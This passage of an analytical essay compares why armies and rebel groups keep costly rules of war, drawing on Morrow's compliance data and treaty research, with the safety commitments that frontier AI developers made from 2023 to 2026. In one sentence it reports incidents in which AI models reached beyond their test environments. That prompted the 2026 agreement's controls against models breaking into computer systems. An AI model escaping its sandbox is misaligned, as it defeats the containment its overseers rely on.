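# Why Armed Forces and Rebel Groups Keep Rules of Restraint, and What This Implies for Frontier AI Developers

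## Rules of restraint without an enforcer

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. For example, a soldier may not kill an enemy who has surrendered, use poison, or attack a medical unit. Keeping these rules is a burden. An army that takes prisoners must feed and guard them with food and soldiers it could use at the front, and an army that gives up poison loses a weapon. If the enemy ignores the same rules, the side that keeps them bears the whole burden and the enemy gains an advantage. No authority above the two sides reliably punishes violations.

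Some rules of restraint without an enforcer collapse in the first weeks of a war, while others hold for years, even between enemies who are trying to destroy each other. Scholars of law and politics have long argued about why. Since 2023 the question has also applied to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They have published promises to hold back under certain conditions while competing hard with one another, and for many of these promises no authority punishes a breach.

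In a draft book chapter for the Institute for International Law and Justice's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* at New York University, the political scientist James Morrow of the University of Michigan writes that parties at war have no higher authority to appeal to, so a law of war works only as far as they enforce it on themselves. He draws on the game theory idea of an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only their own conduct. Driving on the right is an equilibrium because a driver who switches sides alone will crash. A rule of war is harder to sustain because a side may gain by cheating, at least until the enemy responds. For the rule to hold, keeping it must be each side's best reply to what the other does, and each must expect the other to keep it. The rule can therefore fail because a government openly rejects it and that expectation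 never forms, or because both governments accept it on paper and one then finds that breaking it is worthwhile.

Realists in international relations, such as John Mearsheimer, doubt that rules themselves do much to restrain states. They hold that states with no government above them must distrust one another and rely on their own power. On this view, a state keeps the rules it already had an interest in keeping, and law at most helps states make their positions clear and strike useful bargains. Constructivists, such as Alexander Wendt, answer that a state's idea of its own interest depends on shared understandings of whether it is an enemy, rival or friend to others, and of how a state in that role behaves. If the realists are right, a written promise adds little to the interests behind it, and the same would be true of a company's promise.

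### Restraint, compliance and enforcement

A restraint norm is a shared rule against using a method or advantage available to an actor. A belligerent is a state or organised armed group that is party to an armed conflict. Compliance is conduct that matches the rule, whatever the reason. Enforcement is the punishment of violations by an authority with power over all the parties.

The definition of compliance leaves out a group's reasons because outsiders can see conduct far more easily than motives. Terry and McQuinn use the narrower term "restraint" in *The Roots of Restraint in War*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. They define it as deliberate action to limit violence, which excludes a fall in attacks with a mechanical cause, such as mass desertion, a break in the supply of weapons, or the weather.

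An example from South Sudan shows how hard it is to infer a motive from an event. In April 2017 three armed parties fought over the town of Kodok, and looters stripped all of it except the hospital. The ICRC had evacuated the patients and staff, padlocked the wooden doors, and asked contacts at several levels of each party's command to spare the building. Its staff returned to find the padlocks in place. But looters had stripped the ICRC's own compound, and the same approach had failed to protect hospitals elsewhere in the country. The ICRC later concluded that commanders had wanted the population to stay in the town, and that this was a major factor in the order to protect the hospital. The commanders complied deliberately, though respect for the law may have played only a modest part.

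### The laws of war in outline

The modern law of war grew out of two families of treaties. One, the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, deals mainly with how armies fight. Under the regulations annexed to *Hague Convention IV* (1907), the right of belligerents to choose means of injuring the enemy "is not unlimited". The regulations ban using poison, killing soldiers who have surrendered, declaring that an army will take no prisoners, and bombarding undefended towns. A captor must house, feed and clothe prisoners as it does its own troops, unless the two sides agree otherwise.

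The Geneva Conventions protect people who are not fighting or are no longer fighting. States adopted the first in 1864, for wounded soldiers in the field, and one on prisoners of war in 1929. The ICRC's *The origins of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* reports that a Red Cross conference approved a draft to protect enemy civilians in 1934, but the draft never reached a diplomatic conference and so protected nobody in the Second World War. In 1949 states adopted four Conventions, which cover the wounded and sick on land, the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and, with the fourth, civilians. States added two Additional Protocols in 1977, one for wars between states and one for civil wars.

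A state formally accepts a treaty as binding by ratifying it. By signing, a state usually only announces an intention to accept it. Under Hague Convention IV, a government deposited its ratification with the Dutch government, which sent certified copies to the other powers. A government that wanted to withdraw had to give written notice, which took effect only after a year. Morrow argues that public negotiation and formal ratification help each state learn what the rule is and who else accepts it, and that self-enforcement depends on this shared expectation.

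The Hague and Geneva rules differ on what happens when a belligerent has not joined the treaty. Hague Convention IV applied only if every belligerent in the war was a party to it, so a single ally that had not joined could, on paper, release everyone. The 1949 Geneva Conventions commit states to respect the rules "in all circumstances", even when the enemy breaks them. In wars between states, they also forbid reprisals (breaches that answer the enemy's earlier breach) against the people they protect, as the ICRC's *What Is International Humanitarian Law?* explains. The legal obligation does not settle whether belligerents in fact go on keeping a rule that the enemy has broken.

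Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions, which only states can join, but the Conventions also set rules for rebel groups. Article 3, which is identical in all four Conventions, applies to civil wars and sets minimum duties for "each Party to the conflict". Each side must treat humanely anyone who takes no active part in the fighting, including fighters who have laid down their arms. The article prohibits murder, torture, hostage-taking and executions without a proper trial, and requires the parties to collect and care for the wounded. The second Additional Protocol adds rules if the state concerned has joined it and the rebel group has a responsible command and holds enough territory to carry on sustained operations. According to the ICRC's *Who is bound by IHL?* (2017), 167 states had joined the protocol by March 2014.

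Customary law forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. It binds even states that never signed the treaties, and in civil wars it binds armed groups too. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal treated the Hague rules as customary law, holding that all civilised nations recognised them by 1939. Refworld, the United Nations refugee agency's document library, reproduces the passage.

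A rebel commander is bound by rules that his movement had no part in making. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions also encourages the warring parties to bring the rest of the Conventions into force between them by special agreement, so he may accept more rules. Under another clause, applying the article does not change the parties' legal status. A government can therefore apply it without recognising the rebels, and the rebels gain no legal standing by obeying it.

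Enforcement is the weak part of this system. States have the main responsibility and must pass criminal laws against the gravest violations and try offenders, but a government that ordered a crime has little reason to prosecute it. The International Criminal Court, created by a 1998 treaty, is meant to step in only when a state with jurisdiction is genuinely unable or unwilling to act.

Morrow recounts a case of punishment without a common judge. On 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce Japan's surrender, officers under Colonel Yoshinao Sato beheaded seventeen captured American airmen outside Fukuoka, a city that American bombers had set on fire that June. They acted under a 1942 Japanese law that classed air raids on Japan as violations of international law and allowed the death penalty for them. In December 1948 a military commission convicted Sato and 24 other officers, and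 in 1950 General Douglas MacArthur commuted the nine death sentences. Each side had punished what it regarded as the other's crimes, and the commission could sit only because Japan had lost.

### What AI developers promise

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines the category in law. According to a summary on the website TensorFeed, the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars.

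A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. The company names the capabilities that worry it, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for each, tests its models against the thresholds, and states in advance which safeguards it must have in place before it continues. Some safeguards limit what users can get out of a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and others protect the model from theft.

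OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model, because a dangerous model can do harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI both pays for the safeguards and decides which ones it needs. A group of its leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

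Some frameworks have gone further and included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release when the required safeguards are missing. Anthropic made one in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind. The disadvantage of restraint is clearest here, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its place among the leaders. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, report that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 because of this worry. One answer to it is a conditional commitment, which binds a company only if its rivals behave in a stated way.

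People call these promises voluntary because no law required the companies to make them. The White House used the word in the title of its 2023 announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*. It still fits the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump described that agreement as "morally binding" and that nobody announced a means of enforcing it.

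The label "voluntary" is less exact than it used to be, though. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the companies' frameworks, so part of what companies once promised is now a legal duty. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes practices that address Californian and European rules from internal practices that go beyond what the law requires, and "voluntary" now best describes the internal ones.

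The case for comparing AI developers with warring parties is that they face a similar problem. A developer that holds back while its rivals press on bears the disadvantage alone, and it has had no higher authority it could rely on to hold the others to the same rule. Written rules of war have been kept and broken for more than a century, so there is a long record to learn from, whereas the companies' own frameworks go back only to 2023.

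The objection to this comparison is that developers are market competitors, not enemies, and live under governments that can pass laws and courts that can award damages. Duball notes that OpenAI already faces a class action over the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Shooting a prisoner is also much easier to define than an adequate safeguard for a model that nobody has built yet.

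### Four reasons to keep a costly rule

Research on war suggests four mechanisms that could sustain compliance where enforcement is weak. One is reciprocity, which means keeping a rule because the other side keeps it, and only for as long as they do. For example, two neighbours might both stay quiet after ten at night until one starts drilling at midnight and the other stops keeping quiet too.

Reputation works because others use an actor's past conduct to predict its future conduct. A plumber does a careful job even for a customer who is about to move abroad, because the neighbours will ask how it went.

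Legitimacy seeking means keeping rules to be accepted as the rightful holder of some status. For example, an unlicensed tour guide follows the licensed guides' code to the letter, hoping that their association will one day admit him. Unlike the plumber, who wants people to trust his work, he wants them to accept that he is a guide.

Internal discipline is the training, orders, sanctions and shared identity through which an organisation makes its own members keep a rule. Cooks in a good kitchen wash their hands even when no inspector is present, because the head chef taught them to, sends home those who don't, and has made it part of what being a cook there means. Unlike the other three, internal discipline concerns whether members follow a rule that the organisation already wants to keep. A government may want to spare prisoners to protect its own captured soldiers or its reputation, and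 still fail if its soldiers shoot them.

The mechanisms can work together, and it is often hard to tell from conduct alone which of them are operating. It may also be that none are, because those who accept a rule would have behaved the same way without it. This is called screening, and where it occurs, many signatures and a good record of compliance are weak evidence that the rule changed anyone's behavior.

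## Compliance in war, and whether the rules cause it

Belligerents may comply with a rule for reasons unrelated to it, so even a perfect record of compliance does not show that the rule had any effect. If a town set a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour, nearly every driver would obey it without slowing down. Researchers can tell fairly well how often belligerents keep the laws of war, but they still disagree about whether belligerents would have behaved differently without them.

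### How often belligerents keep the rules

*Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes a dataset on the wars between states in the twentieth century. It pairs each state with every enemy it fought and scores how the state treated that enemy on nine issues: prisoners of war, the wounded, civilians, aerial bombing, chemical and biological weapons, conduct at sea, cultural property, ceasefires and declarations of war. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War, for example, is scored separately from Germany's treatment of French prisoners. *Fear, Hope, and War* (Belanger, 2014) reused the data and counted 222 of these one-way pairings in 48 wars between 1899 and 1991.

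Each case has two main scores from 1 to 4, one for how serious the violations were and one for how common they were. A minor violation might be failing to separate prisoners by nationality in a camp, and a major one is shooting soldiers as they surrender. The researchers also recorded whether violations were government policy or the acts of individual soldiers, how clearly they broke the law, and how good the evidence was. Morrow then sorted the cases into four levels. Full compliance means the sources report no violations. High compliance allows minor violations, or major ones if they were infrequent. Low compliance means major violations were common, though the side did not ignore the rule altogether. Noncompliance means major violations occurred on a massive scale.

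In the 2009 draft chapters that the IILJ circulated, Morrow counts 947 cases that rest on evidence about the side in question, leaving out declarations of war because they come only at the start of a war. He found full compliance in 385 cases (41%), high compliance in 306 (32%), low compliance in 195 (21%) and noncompliance in 61 (6%).

The label "high compliance" is generous, so these figures don't show good conduct in nearly three quarters of cases. In 266 of the 306 cases with that label, the side committed some major violations, though not often. Together with the cases at the two lower levels, that makes 522 cases, or 55% of the total, in which a belligerent committed major violations against that enemy.

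Chemical and biological weapons also raise the average. Morrow counted a side as fully compliant if the specialist histories mention no use of these weapons, and assumed that any belligerent could have acquired them. A small army that never thought of using gas therefore gets the same score as a large one that held its stocks back. Neither side broke the rule in 79 of 102 pairs of enemies, and by the manuscript's figures this issue accounts for about 172 of the 385 cases of full compliance. Without it, the share of full compliance falls from 41% to about 29%.

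The percentages also count each case equally, regardless of the number of victims. According to Belanger, Germany killed 3.3 million of the 5.7 million Soviet soldiers it captured in the Second World War. That counts as one case, as does the treatment of a handful of prisoners in a short border war. Each case covers a whole war, even if conduct changed during it. French use of gas in the First World War began with a few minor violations and became centrally directed from the Battle of Verdun in 1916, and the French score reflects the later conduct.

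Armies hide their atrocities and accuse their enemies of invented ones. Morrow preferred historians who wrote decades later and could sort out the accusations, but for obscure wars he sometimes had only a single sentence in a book. In some cases he had to infer conduct from numbers. For example, if a side returned very few prisoners after heavy fighting, it had probably killed many of those it could have captured. He scored the quality of the evidence and checked that his main results held when he gave less weight to cases with weaker evidence.

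### Why good conduct may not be the rule's doing

Even if all 947 cases had shown full compliance, sceptics would not have credited the treaties, because governments that already mean to comply are more likely to join. This is called screening. Ratifying takes political effort and breaking a treaty is embarrassing, so a government that plans to use gas has good reason to stay out. Comparing members with non-members therefore cannot separate the effect of joining from the intentions governments already had.

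The war data show signs of screening. A state can attach a reservation to its ratification, stating that it does not accept some part of the treaty. Morrow finds that non-democratic states with a reservation committed more violations than those without one. The effect is small, but it suggests that these governments' statements at ratification were a fair guide to their later conduct.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, call this the most common worry in research on treaties and trace it to a 1996 article by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. That article also discusses an agreement's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The 200-kilometre speed limit has almost no depth. If governments mostly negotiate shallow agreements, high compliance may mean only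 that the agreements required little. Deeper agreements give members more to gain by cheating, so they need stronger enforcement, which the laws of war mostly lack.

The depth argument fits the ban on gas in the many wars where nobody had a use for it. It fits the rules on prisoners less well, since guarding and feeding captured soldiers takes men and supplies in almost any war. If the rules required nothing, there would also not be major violations in more than half of all cases. But the violations show only that the rules were a burden on those who broke them, and the armies that kept the rules may have had their own reasons for doing so.

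Belanger gives one such reason. Using the same compliance scores, he estimated that states which complied more than their enemies tended to get better outcomes in war, on every issue except ceasefires. One explanation is that enemy soldiers are more willing to surrender if they expect decent treatment. If that is right, a shrewd government would spare prisoners even without a treaty, and its good strategy could be mistaken for an effect of the treaty. The causation could also run the other way, because winning makes it easier for an army to behave well.

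There is evidence against the premise that states accept only rules they already want. In *Social Pressure and the Making of Wartime Civilian Protection Rules*, Mantilla uses archives from several countries to explain how states came to adopt the core rules on protecting civilians in the 1970s. He concludes that Third World and socialist states put social pressure on other states, which accepted the rules partly to save face. Whether those states later obeyed the rules is a separate question, and a government that signs to save face may be more tempted than most to break its word.

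### Screening and constraint can work together

The sharpest exchange about screening concerned a monetary rule rather than the laws of war. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty bars states that accept it from restricting payments abroad for things such as imports. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting the article made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions in the second year after it had last done so. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) objected that the states that accepted the article were different to begin with. She used a Heckman selection model, which estimates who joins and how members behave together, and allows for unmeasured factors that influence both. Her estimate for the same year was 13 points.

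Simmons and Hopkins replied that screening did not explain most of the drop. Von Stein had also changed other parts of the calculation, including how it treated the time since a state's last restriction. When they added only the correction for selection to her model, the effect fell from 16 points to 13. They also argued that her model could not give reliable estimates because one variable predicted membership almost perfectly. They then matched states that had accepted the article with similar states that had not, and found an effect close to the original one. Matching makes the comparison depend less on the choice of statistical model, but it can only match states on characteristics researchers have measured.

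They argue more generally that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. The governments that join are mostly those that expect to comply. If circumstances later tempt some of them to break the rule, they will try harder to keep it than non-members in the same position, because they have staked their reputations on keeping their word. On this argument, evidence that members were already inclined to comply does not show that joining had no effect. The effect may be a different size in war, where defeat can harm a government far more than a currency crisis and outsiders cannot easily see what happens in a prison camp.

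Morrow goes further and treats screening as part of how the laws of war work. A state that plans to violate a rule will prefer not to ratify, because ratifying would lead others to expect restraint from it. An enemy can therefore infer something about a state's intentions from whether it ratified, and may act differently as a result.

*Modeling Minutia*, a companion chapter (Morrow 2009), gives the mathematics behind this. Two soldiers from opposing armies meet, and each decides whether to honour a rule or violate it. If both honour it, each gets a payoff of 0, and if both violate it, each gets −1. A soldier who violates while the other honours gets T, the temptation, minus a personal cost that varies from soldier to soldier between 0 and 1. His victim gets V, the vulnerability. When V is less than −1, a soldier who is sure the other will violate does better to violate too.

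When T = 0.2 and V = −1.05, the model has three equilibria in which the two armies behave alike. About 21% of soldiers commit violations in the first, about 94% in the second, and all of them in the third. The soldiers, temptations and dangers are the same in all three, and only what the soldiers expect of the enemy differs.

Joint ratification, in which both sides have formally accepted the same treaty, could steer two armies towards the equilibrium with few violations. The treaty would then change conduct even if every member had already wanted restraint on the condition that its enemy was restrained too. The model shows how this could happen, but testing whether it does requires data.

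If Morrow is right, campaigners who press reluctant governments to ratify may do some harm. Chilton points out in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's 2014 book *Order Within Anarchy*, that other states can learn little about how a government will fight from a signature it was strong-armed into giving. Pressure looks more useful if Simmons and Hopkins are right, because even a reluctant member has put its reputation at stake.

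### Whether treaty parties treat enemies better

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, tested whether treaties affected the killing of civilians. They estimated how many civilians each side intentionally killed in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003, then used a regression to compare treaty parties with non-parties. They took the logarithm of the number killed so that a few enormous massacres would not dominate the results. The regression controlled for factors such as the type of government, the balance of military strength, the length of the war and each side's strategy.

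They found no evidence that parties to the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians, even when both sides were parties. The result held when they excluded the two world wars or military occupations, or used a different statistical model.

The kind of war did predict killing. States killed significantly more civilians in long wars, in wars for expansive aims, and when they fought by attrition (wearing the enemy down) or against guerrillas. Valentino and colleagues measured each strategy by the share of the war in which it was used. The Boers in South Africa fought conventionally against Britain from October 1899 and then as guerrillas from July 1900 to May 1902, so their strategy was coded as 70% guerrilla. Valentino and colleagues conclude that belligerents kill civilians when they expect it to force an early surrender or to damage the enemy's war production. This is close to the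 realist view that interests determine how states behave.

Failing to find an effect does not establish that there is none. Estimates of intentional civilian deaths are rough and could hide a modest benefit from treaty membership. Membership also committed states to less protection for civilians before the fourth Geneva Convention, since a "treaty party" in either world war had accepted little on the subject beyond the Hague rules.

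Morrow's data initially appear to support the same conclusion. He judged conduct by the latest treaty on each issue, whether or not a state had accepted it, so he could compare parties and non-parties by the same standard. The table shows how the 947 cases divide.

| Level of compliance | State had ratified | State had not ratified | Both sides had ratified | One or neither had ratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
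| Full | 41% | 40% | 42% | 39% |
| High | 32% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| Low | 20% | 22% | 17% | 24% |
| Noncompliance | 7% | 5% | 7% | 6% |

A state's own ratification makes almost no difference here. Cases of low compliance are somewhat fewer when both sides have ratified, but Morrow describes the columns as hardly different. He gives two reasons to look beyond this comparison. Ratification may make each side more willing to answer violations in kind, so in some pairs where both had ratified, both would end up behaving badly. Ratification also varies by issue. For example, no state has ratified a treaty on aerial bombing, because none has existed.

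His later tables show that averaging over all issues can hide a link between ratification and compliance. He adds the compliance levels of the two sides, each from 1 for full compliance to 4 for noncompliance, so 2 is the best possible joint score and 8 the worst. Over all issues, the average is almost the same whether both sides had ratified (3.78) or neither had (3.74). He then divides the issues by who can break the rule. Where ordinary soldiers can do so on their own initiative, as with prisoners and civilians, the average is 4.40 when both sides had ratified and 5.09 when neither had. On the remaining issues, such as gas and bombing, the averages are 2.84 and 3.21.

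Pairs in which both sides had ratified did better within each group, but the advantage disappears when the groups are combined, because joint ratification was much more common on the issues where conduct is worst. Similarly, a hospital that admits the sickest patients can have an ordinary death rate even if it treats every kind of patient better than its neighbours do.

This is why Morrow used multivariate analysis, which estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant. His main model, an ordered probit, predicts which of the four levels of compliance a case will fall into. It accounts for the issue, the enemy's conduct, the balance of power, how bloody the war was, who started it and who lost. The issue mattered most. Joint ratification made full compliance slightly more likely and strengthened the two sides' tendency to match each other's conduct. Among democracies, a state's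 own ratification also mattered.

These results conflict with those of Valentino and colleagues less than they seem. Treatment of civilians has the worst record of any issue in Morrow's data, with at least one side committing violations in 88 of 90 pairs of enemies. Valentino and colleagues therefore looked for a treaty effect where the laws of war work worst, while Morrow's estimate also covers gas, ceasefires and the treatment of prisoners. They also counted only deaths, whereas he scored a wider range of conduct, including torture and the detention of enemy civilians.

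Some disagreement remains. Morrow's model estimates the effect of ratification across all eight issues together, so its estimate could be right on average and wrong about civilians. For civilians alone, I would trust the null result more than the pooled estimate.

Treaties might also protect civilians through states that are not fighting. Appel and Prorok (2018), in *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, studied wars between states over the same years, 1900 to 2003. They found that belligerents killed fewer civilians when more of their allies and trading partners had ratified treaties against targeting them. They attribute this to belligerents' fear that those partners would punish them. A study that measured only whether the belligerent itself had signed would miss this effect. But states do not choose their allies and trading partners at random, so a form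 of the screening problem applies here too.

### What evidence could separate cause from selection

The ideal experiment would assign treaties to states at random. Since that is impossible, researchers look for comparisons in which the state's character stays the same.

One way to test whether the rules cause restraint is to compare how a single state treats different enemies. Germany and the western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners of war before the Second World War, but the Soviet Union had not. Chilton, citing Morrow's book, reports that about 4% of the western soldiers in German camps died, compared with 57% of the Russians. Since the German government and army were the same on both fronts, Germany's general willingness to obey the law cannot explain the gap.

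Joint ratification could explain the difference, but so could Nazi racial ideology and the aims of the war in the east. Morrow dates Germany's first violation against Soviet prisoners to 22 June 1941, the first day of the invasion, and judges that Germany had clearly decided that humane treatment was not in its interest. Such a government might well have killed the prisoners whatever Moscow had signed. The comparison rules out one kind of selection, but it cannot separate the effect of who the enemy was from the effect of whether the enemy had ratified.

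Another approach is to compare a state's conduct on issues that a treaty covers with its conduct on issues that no treaty covers. This is difficult because states that behave well or badly on one issue tend to do the same on others. Morrow compared each state's record on each issue with his model's prediction. In 15 of 28 pairs of issues, a state that did better than predicted on one also tended to do better than predicted on the other, and no pair showed a significant opposite tendency. Something about the state, perhaps its army's discipline or its government's attitude, seems to shape its conduct on several issues at once. A study that ignores this could mistake the effect of such traits for the effect of a treaty.

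Comparing a state's behavior before and after it ratifies a treaty works better for payment restrictions, which researchers can observe every year, than for war. Most states fight few wars, and those wars differ greatly. Every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions, so researchers studying new wars can no longer compare members with non-members. Governments that joined mainly under outside pressure would make a more useful comparison, since joining is weaker evidence of their intentions, though the pressure might also affect how they fight.

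Morrow's data also leave out wars within countries, which make up most wars today. *New Statistics on Civilian Targeting*, a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, reports on research that combined three datasets from Uppsala in Sweden and found that states and non-state groups were equally likely to target civilians. Only states can ratify the Geneva Conventions, so if membership strongly restrained them, one might expect them to target civilians less. But governments and rebels also differ in weapons, money and control of territory, which could hide an effect.

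The best evidence about a single decision may be the reasons people gave at the time. Orders, minutes and interviews can show whether commanders mentioned a treaty, feared retaliation or had another purpose, as the ICRC learned when it asked why the hospital at Kodok survived. Such records cannot show how common each motive is, and commanders who spared prisoners for practical reasons may prefer to cite the law afterwards.

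Recent quantitative work has also started to measure compliance in machines. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests how large language models choose military targets, using humanitarian law and an American military measure of acceptable civilian casualties. Researchers can see every decision in a simulation, which no archive of a real war allows. In principle, they can run the same scenario with and without a rule, a comparison that history does not provide. But the results would apply to the models, not to soldiers who are frightened, angry or under orders.

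## What AI developers promised and what happened

Researchers who study the laws of war can start from a treaty that names a forbidden act and a list of the states that accepted it. The AI industry's record of promises is shorter and looser. Between July 2023 and September 2026, developers made three sets of joint promises at the invitation of governments, and many also published their own safety frameworks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all three sets.

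### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed with the Biden administration in July 2023. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They promised to guard the weights of unreleased models, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, and to reward outsiders who report faults. They also promised tools for recognising AI-made sound and images, public reports on what each major new model can and cannot do, research on harms such as bias, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

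No commitment on this list requires a company to withhold a model if the red team finds something alarming. Most of the commitments are duties to act, so they resemble the duty to feed prisoners more than the ban on poison.

Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they also covered only those more powerful overall than any the industry had released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could release a model as powerful as GPT-4 without testing it or reporting on it and still have kept its commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, though few of them were near the frontier. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scope changed at the same time to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. Apple became the sixteenth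 signatory in July 2024.

The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments. Nobody had set up a way to check whether the companies kept them.

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had not given the British government's testing institute pre-release access.

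### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The second set of joint promises dates from 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul, when sixteen companies accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and xAI from the United States. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's official list in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

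Each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold.

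The last clause is a full restraint norm, because it calls for a company to give up a product it could otherwise sell. But each company chooses its own thresholds, as if every army could decide for itself what counts as poison. The two governments tried to limit that freedom by saying that companies should take advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", and that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they say so publicly and give reasons.

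The transparency promises give companies even more discretion. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, examines two of them: to assess risks before and during training, again "as appropriate", and to be open about all this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. Belfield suggests what a company could disclose before it starts training a model, either to everyone or only to its government: the expected dates, the amount of computing power, a description of the data, and the model's expected capabilities.

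Outsiders could use each of these details to check the others. Developers can roughly predict a model's capability from the amount of data and computation used to train it, so a government could question a company that forecast a harmless model from an enormous training run. Belfield thinks the burden would be small because companies already hold the information, though rivals could use some of it to guess costs and release dates. The Seoul text does not specifically require any of these details, so a company that disclosed none of them could still argue that it had kept its promise.

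By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks and later expanded them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, credits them with this but finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some thresholds have no numbers, some frameworks lack a truly independent audit, and some leave unclear who decides. At Google DeepMind, for example, outsiders cannot tell which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has thresholds but no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision, although it had promised in Seoul to set one out.

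### The Joint Commitment of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement at the White House. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence; "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of Musk's SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft had signed both earlier sets of promises but did not sign this one.

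The agreement has four points. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to stop models from breaking into computer systems. This responds to a series of incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments. An internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find. An independent external auditor should also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports.

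Three of the four points are therefore about checking the first, and the 2023 commitments had nothing comparable. But none of the points sets a capability threshold or specifies when a company should stop, so the agreement commits companies to less restraint than the Seoul commitments did. It creates no new legal requirements, though the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

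It is also unclear how much the agreement changed. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised to. OpenAI, for instance, already had its board committee on safeguards and halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, so at least one signatory was holding back without the agreement. This is the screening problem again, and it will make a good record under the agreement hard to interpret.

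The text originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

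The deadline for the board committee to meet is less firm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by 31 January, so a company whose committee never met could still claim to have kept its commitment. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no deadline to finish, so a company could meet its own deadline by hiring one on New Year's Eve, long before anyone had examined its controls.

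### Scoring the White House commitments

The 2023 commitments are the only joint promises old enough to have a detailed record. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on them. The text included no test of whether a company had done enough, so they divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the document's exact words. The three indicators for red-teaming were whether a company's own staff did it, whether outsiders did it, and whether it covered all the risks on the White House's list. Scoring every company on every indicator required 480 judgments.

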